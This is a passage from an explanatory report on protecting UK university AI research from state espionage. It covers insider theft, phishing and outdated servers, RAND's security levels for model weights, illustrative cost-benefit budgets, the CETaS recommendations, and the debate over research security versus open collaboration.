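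A jury heard this evidence and the defence's reply to it, so it is much firmer than MI5's unpublished evidence about CGTRI. It is weaker as evidence that the Chinese state directed the theft. Economic espionage under American law requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, but the thief need not have acted on its orders. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, which is much weaker evidence of direction than instructions from an MSS officer on which files to take would be.

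His methods would be easier to use at most universities. Google could later reconstruct which files he had uploaded, but a research group may keep no record of who copies what. Most insiders who copy files are doing nothing wrong. A doctoral student who takes a model home on a memory stick, for example, may be planning to work over the weekend. A university that treated every copy as suspicious would annoy its researchers and learn little.

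Nationality would be an even worse test. A university that watched only its Chinese researchers would treat many honest people unfairly and miss anyone else a state had paid. Ding's undisclosed work for other companies and his steady copying of files unrelated to his current task were better warning signs, and an employer can ask about or look for both in anyone.

### How these routes and hacking support each other

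Several topics on MI5's list would help hackers. Research on covert communications could make it harder for a university to notice an intruder's program contacting its control server. Better steganography could let the intruder send out stolen files hidden inside ordinary-looking images. A British academic who contributes to such a project could therefore be helping the MSS hack another university.

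A joint project can also make phishing easier. After a year of collaboration, the foreign partner knows who handles the data, which file-sharing service the group uses and how its members write to each other. These details would help an attacker write a convincing message. An intelligence service could learn the same things by reading the partner's email, even if the partner never intended to help.

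Hacking can also help with recruitment, since stolen emails and staff records may show who has a grievance or needs money. A recruiter could then tailor an offer to that person without revealing how much the recruiter already knows.

An insider may provide the access that hackers find hardest to get. The intruders at the Australian National University spent weeks working through the network to reach the human resources database, which a member of staff with the right account could have opened on the first day. An insider who gives hackers a password also makes the theft harder to explain afterwards, because the logs record a login from a genuine employee's account.

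These combinations are inferences from separate cases, and the NCSC's 2019 judgement that states would use hacking together with partnerships and seconded students supports them only in general terms. Even so, a university that finds someone has copied a dataset should ask about recent collaborators, consultancy work and departing staff as well as suspicious logins. Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point told Muncaster that universities need to check who can reach their datasets, source code and AI models, as well as the names on research agreements. In many universities, one office approves collaborations, another handles personnel and a third watches the network, so each may notice something slightly odd that looks serious only when combined with what the others have seen.

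## Deciding what to protect first, and what protection costs open research

No single measure blocks every route to a group's research. For example, checking funders would not have stopped the email that let intruders into the Australian National University (ANU), and stronger logins don't protect against a hidden funder. A group with limited time and money has to decide what matters most before choosing how to protect it.

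### Six choices for a research group

The dementia group can start by sorting what it holds into three levels. The patients' scans, the scanner manufacturer's design files and the unpublished weights would go at the top, draft papers, code and mailboxes in the middle, and anything already public at the bottom. The scores worked out earlier are a reasonable first draft. Sorting doesn't block any route of attack by itself, but it keeps the group from spending money to guard files that anyone can download. In a university it usually fails because nobody is responsible for the list. A list drawn up at the start of a grant will also be wrong by the end, since publication can move the weights from the top level to the bottom. The group could review the list whenever it signs a data agreement or submits a paper, since both already involve paperwork.

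The next choice is how many people and machines can reach the top level. A smaller number makes it harder for an intruder to get there from an ordinary account, and leaves fewer insiders who could copy the files. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance a year of taking over each account with access, independently of the others. With thirty accounts, the chance of losing at least one is about 26% (1 − 0.99^30). With six, it is about 6%. RAND (2024), in its study of how AI companies can protect model weights, points out that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy however well the company guards the main one. Universities tend to give too many people access because they want to help. For example, a professor opens a folder to the whole group because one student needs the data before a deadline, and nobody closes it again. Too strict a limit can also backfire, because people who can't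 get an account may borrow a colleague's, as happened with UK Biobank's data.

Stronger logins block phishing and fake login pages. The hackers who impersonated AI policy advisers in July 2026 could capture a session even when the target used multi-factor authentication, so the type of second factor matters. A hardware security key is a small device that works only with the web address where its owner registered it, so a copied page at another address can't collect anything usable on the real site. RAND puts such keys in the second of its five security levels, which makes them a fairly basic measure. They fail when the university keeps text-message codes as a fallback for people who lose their key, because the attacker can ask for a code instead. Old mail servers may accept only a password, and a key can't protect a session if malware is already running on the laptop.

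Patching blocks the route through exposed equipment, which APT29 used in 2020 and the three Chinese contractors used later. A university may struggle to patch everything because it doesn't know what it has. A department may own a server that nobody has logged in to since the grant ended, or a laboratory instrument whose maker no longer issues updates. Disconnecting such a machine is often the cheapest solution. Home computers are harder to protect. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password-storage company, where a breach began with media software on an employee's own computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. A university that updates all its own servers could still lose research through outdated software on a doctoral student's computer.

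Logs let investigators find out which route an intruder used and what the intruder took, though they don't keep anyone out. ANU's intruders did most of their work more than three months before anyone noticed them. A university that kept logs for only 90 days would already have deleted the records of that work. A year is a safer minimum for the systems that hold top-level data. The university should also send copies to a separate machine, because ANU's intruders erased the logs they could reach. Storing logs costs money, and a department that runs its own servers may never have switched logging on.

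Finally, the group should agree before an incident whom to call. *AI Security Priorities*, the expert ranking, placed incident response playbooks third among the most cost-effective steps in the field. A research group's playbook could be a single page listing the university's security team, the research office, the hospital or company that supplied the data, and the person who decides whether to disconnect a machine. The security team would contact the NCSC, and the university's data protection officer would handle the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach of personal data. The usual mistake is for each office to treat its own part of the incident as a small problem, as ANU's IT staff did with the intruders' second base.

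### The schemes on offer

The main official advice is Trusted Research. It comes from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), MI5's protective-security arm, and dates from 2019, according to Wonkhe. The NPSA advises researchers to consider who a partner is, what the partner could do with the work and what the contract allows. This advice is aimed at ways of obtaining research that need no hacking. It is voluntary, and it can't identify funders whose links to an intelligence service are secret.

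For personal data, a secure research environment is the most useful tool. Researchers log in from outside, analyse the data on the holder's machines and take away only their results. An intruder who steals a researcher's password can then look at records but should have trouble copying them in bulk. The weak point is the export of results, as UK Biobank discovered, so somebody has to check what leaves. Checking is slow, and it is harder for AI models because a trained model can memorise some of the records, which a checker cannot recognise by looking at billions of numerical weights.

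The government's Research Collaboration Advice Team helps universities with particular foreign partnerships. In March 2026, it reported having 19 staff, 13 of them advisers, and contact with more than 155 institutions since March 2022 (Research Collaboration Advice Team, 2026). AI was among the six topics it advised on most. The team had managed over 500 cases in four years, roughly ten a year for each adviser. It has enough capacity for the difficult cases but far too little to check every project at every university.

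The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* tells researchers to approach it through their institution's nominated contact rather than directly, and to ask the research office if they don't know who that is. This may be sensible, since it lets one person see several odd requests together, but a lecturer facing a deadline may well not bother.

The UK vets students through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, a visa check that, according to UK Parliament, covers fields where research could help spread weapons technology. It can stop someone with known military links from getting legitimate access. It is much less useful against a recruiter who approaches a researcher after the visa is granted, and no use if the researcher is British.

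Under export controls, a researcher needs a licence to send certain military or dual-use goods, software and technical information abroad, and an email can count as sending. Export controls come first in the advice team's list of the issues universities raise most often. They can stop a lawful collaboration from handing over something dangerous, but they rely on the sender to recognise that the item is controlled. This is hard in AI, where a model that finds lorries and one that finds tanks may differ only in their training data. Controls also do little about information that is already public.

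### RAND's five security levels

RAND's levels describe how strong an attacker a system can probably resist. The December reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic used these levels. RAND drew on interviews with more than thirty experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor authentication, regular updates, access logs |
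| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, a programme to detect insider theft |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
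| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought level 3 was enough protection against any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

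A university group could reasonably aim for level 2 throughout and add parts of level 3 for its most valuable files. This would stop many of the methods that state-backed hackers have used against universities, which were mostly fake login pages and old software flaws. It would not reliably stop skilled state-backed hackers who had chosen the group as a target.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since drafted requirements for AI companies that want the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections and for buildings that meet standards for handling American intelligence secrets. Even people cleared for the most sensitive areas would have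 to work there in pairs. The draft also requires security features that today's AI chips don't fully have, and its drafters are unsure whether a private organisation can vet its staff well enough without government help.

No university could work like that and remain a university. Most of Isambard-AI's thousands of users presumably log in remotely. A university also can't order new features from a chip maker, and it would struggle to keep staff who could neither travel freely nor discuss their work. If a project needs level 5, it is sensible to do it in a government or specialist facility.

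Some of RAND's measures also depend on the size of the model. A cap on how fast data can leave works well for a company with a two-terabyte model, which would take about 23 days to steal at one megabyte per second. At the same speed, stealing a 14-gigabyte university model would take under four hours. To make that theft take 23 days, the university would need a cap of about seven kilobytes per second, which would make the machine almost unusable for exporting ordinary results.

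Know-how is harder to contain than either model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 ways in which such knowledge can leak, and the experts consulted for it thought that human methods, such as getting someone to talk, were highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, but the top two may restrict researchers' travel and conversation. University seminars exist to share ideas, so most groups will have to accept that their ideas leak and concentrate on protecting data, weights and accounts.

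### A budget for one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory of 20 people holds hospital scans and an unpublished model. It could give everyone a hardware security key, find its old servers and update or retire them, or move the scans to a secure research environment. All the figures here are invented. The expected loss a measure avoids in a year is the chance of the intrusion, multiplied by the loss it would cause and by the share of such intrusions the measure would prevent.

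| Measure | Yearly cost | Expected loss avoided | Avoided per pound spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security keys | £4,000 | 5% × £400,000 × 80% = £16,000 | £4.00 |
| Old servers | £10,000 | 3% × £400,000 × 75% = £9,000 | £0.90 |
| Secure environment | £40,000 | 2% × £1,500,000 × 80% = £24,000 | £0.60 |

The £400,000 covers the investigation and lost work but not the loss of the scans, which is counted only in the last row. The keys avoid by far the most loss per pound spent. The secure environment avoids the most loss in total but the least per pound, because it costs ten times as much as the keys.

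Changing two of the guesses together reverses the order. If losing the scans would cost £6 million, because the hospital would withdraw from every joint project, the secure environment avoids £96,000 in expected losses a year, or £2.40 per pound spent. If the chance of a stolen login is only 1%, the keys avoid £3,200, or 80p per pound. Nobody has good figures for either guess, so the laboratory should trust the ranking only where a fairly large error would not change it. The keys avoid at least £1 per pound unless the chance of a stolen login is below 1.25%, which gives them a decent margin.

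The measures also overlap, so a laboratory that adds up the three rows as though they were independent will overestimate the combined benefit. If half of the thefts of scans would start with a stolen login, buying the keys first cuts the chance of losing the scans from 2% to 1.2%. The secure environment then avoids only 36p of expected loss for each pound spent on it.

A more serious problem is that the calculation counts only the £1.5 million the theft would cost the university and leaves out the harm to patients. At a return of 60p per pound, the laboratory would turn down the secure environment. If the harm to patients came to another £1.5 million, the return would be £1.20. Espionage makes this problem worse, because if a state copies a model unnoticed, the university's accounts will never show the loss. A finance office that relies on its own figures will therefore buy protection against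 ransomware before protection against spies.

### The barriers CETaS found

This mismatch fits the 2025 CETaS study, which found that researchers have little incentive to follow the government's non-binding security guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CETaS also blamed the number of government departments involved, which makes it tiring to find out whom to ask. For example, one government web page puts the advice team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while a minister told Parliament in October that it belongs to the new business and science department.

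Academic culture also encourages openness, since careers depend on publishing and journals often want the data and code too. Researchers also share early ideas informally, long before any office has approved a partnership. CETaS called the resulting conflict between academic freedom and research security a "fundamental tension". This conflict is real for data and code, but much less so for passwords and old servers, because journals don't ask researchers to share those.

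Awareness is low, partly because the judgement is difficult. A researcher at an early stage may not know what a method will be useful for, let alone how a foreign army might use it. According to Cardiff University, checking a partner also takes time, and researchers have to do it without a clear view of current threats.

The last barrier is money. CETaS found that some academics have an incentive to accept funding from dubious sources, or to take better-paid jobs with organisations that may have links to hostile states. Security training won't do much about this, because a postdoctoral researcher whose contract is about to end has a practical reason not to ask too many questions about a new offer.

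### What has happened to the thirteen recommendations

CETaS made thirteen recommendations to the government and universities. There has been visible progress on several, though this does not prove that the study caused it.

| Recommendation | What has happened since |
| --- | --- |
| Regular official guidance on high-risk foreign institutions | MI5 publicly named one Chinese institute in September 2026 |
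| More money for the Research Collaboration Advice Team | 19 staff by March 2026, with plans to develop the service |
| More contact between security agencies and universities | A briefing for leaders of over 70 universities in February 2026 |
| Compulsory security training for new staff and research students, as a condition of grants | Ministers promised training in February 2026, but on foreign interference and without that condition |
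| A shared repository of checks on research partners | The UK still had no national database of international collaborations in September 2026, according to Wonkhe |
| Published case studies of threats that someone stopped | MI5's September alert gives its conclusions but little of the detail a case study would need |

There is little public evidence that the other recommendations have been acted on. CETaS recommended grants for research security work, standard security terms in government grants and more effort to attract young people into academic AI research. It also recommended setting up committees to help researchers spot risks, and working with journals to reduce their bias towards research that makes everything public. Digital Watch adds standard risk reviews before publication to this list. TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research* mentions a classified map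 of AI research in universities, which the government could have finished without announcing it.

In the advice team's own survey, the institutions it works with reported more confidence and more formal policies in 2025 than in 2023. But they assessed themselves, and a university can write a policy without changing what its researchers do. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026) still called for better funding of the research security system.

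The UK government announced another reporting route, for university leaders, in February. It has also promised to consult on a new advisory service. The Russell Group welcomed a single point of contact, but a researcher with one worry about a funder and another about a strange login still has at least two places to report them.

### The case against tighter control

Many academics think tighter research security is already doing harm. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) reported on a study that found them critical of the stricter measures, shortly before a planned government strategy. MPs, who want stronger security, made a similar complaint about the current system, saying, according to Times Higher Education, that its slowness forces cautious universities to give up "potentially valuable" collaborations. If an answer comes after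 the grant deadline, a project can fail even though nobody refused it.

The loss may be larger in AI than in most fields. The MPs' report calls China a world-leading science power, and Chinese companies lead in open models. A British group that stops working with Chinese colleagues to protect its own methods could lose more knowledge than it protects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America’s S&T Ecosystem* makes this argument about the United States. It says current controls are costly, exclude talented researchers with connections abroad, cut the country out of discoveries elsewhere, and protect the government's money better than they protect ideas.

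The most personal harm from security measures is suspicion of Chinese colleagues. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of espionage and research-fraud cases, in February 2022, after its own review concluded that the name had encouraged a harmful perception of bias. Britain has had no equivalent programme, but in any country where spies are rare, even an accurate check can flag far more honest people than spies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 researchers have family or professional ties to China and two of them work for its intelligence services. A check that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of honest people would flag about 100 honest researchers and, on average, 1.8 spies. Fewer than one in fifty of those flagged would be guilty. The others would have good reason to look for a job in another country, and some of them would be the researchers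 their groups most need.

Security staff may overlook the harm done by delaying publication for a review. If a group waits three months for clearance, a rival may publish first, and the group would lose its lead just as it feared it would through spying. General-purpose methods in this field age within a year, so a review needs to take days.

The same protection takes a larger share of a small institution's research income. To illustrate, a research security officer who costs £60,000 a year would take 1.2% of a £5 million research income, but about 0.01% of £500 million. In the US, the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) records the view that some less-resourced institutions can't afford to deal with research security at all. If every grant requires such protection, AI research may shift towards a few rich universities.

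### The replies

Those who want tighter control answer that voluntary checks have been tried and have fallen short. Universities had apparently not noticed the Chinese intelligence funding that MI5 described in its September alert. Wonkhe, which is not hostile to universities, thought this suggested a failure of information gathering and due diligence. The case is strong evidence that the checks missed something, but weaker evidence that stricter checks would have found it, because the institute's links to Chinese intelligence were obscure.

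*How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), a report by the US House Select Committee on China, responds to the objections using the committee's investigations, federal enforcement cases and findings by government inspectors. These are better evidence than general warnings. But the report also argues for a particular bill, and cases that investigators pursued can't show how many harmless collaborations the bill would stop.

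A second answer is that controls can be narrow. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said in 2024 that the aim was not "erecting fences around entire institutions or areas of research", according to Times Higher Education. This is right in principle but hard to apply to AI, because the same method is used in medicine, transport and defence. It works better if the controls cover a dataset or a set of weights. The dementia group could publish its method, welcome a Chinese postdoctoral researcher and still keep the scans where nobody of any nationality can copy them. This rule also avoids most of the arithmetic above, because nobody has to guess who the spy is.

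Too little protection can also harm open research. LBC reports lawyers' claims that Sheffield Hallam University stopped Laura Murphy, a professor of human rights, from continuing her research on forced labour in China after pressure from the Chinese authorities. If the claims are true, a foreign state restricted academic freedom more directly than any British security rule discussed here. The remedy in such a case is for the university to stand by its staff, since export licences and login keys would not have helped her.

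The European Union has tried to avoid choosing between freedom and control by leaving more decisions to researchers. The *European Research Security Monitor* describes an approach that relies on self-governance, with information and advice from public authorities. It reports that people in the field support this but want case examples and help designing effective and proportionate measures. CETaS heard much the same in Britain. Self-governance needs information that only governments have, and an academic committee that has never seen a real case will probably either approve everything or refuse out of fear.

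Nobody has published a count of the British AI collaborations that security checks ended, or of the thefts they prevented, so neither side can settle the argument. Until those figures exist, the measures that barely restrict openness should come first: using security keys, closing unused accounts, retiring old servers and keeping logs for a year. They would inconvenience researchers only briefly, and they apply equally to a professor from Leeds and a visitor from Shanghai.

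Rather than pay for more expensive protection, a small university may do best to hold less data. If the hospital keeps the scans in its own secure environment and the researchers log in from outside, the university has no copy to lose and doesn't need to build secure storage. It still has to protect the logins, and the hospital has to check what the researchers export.
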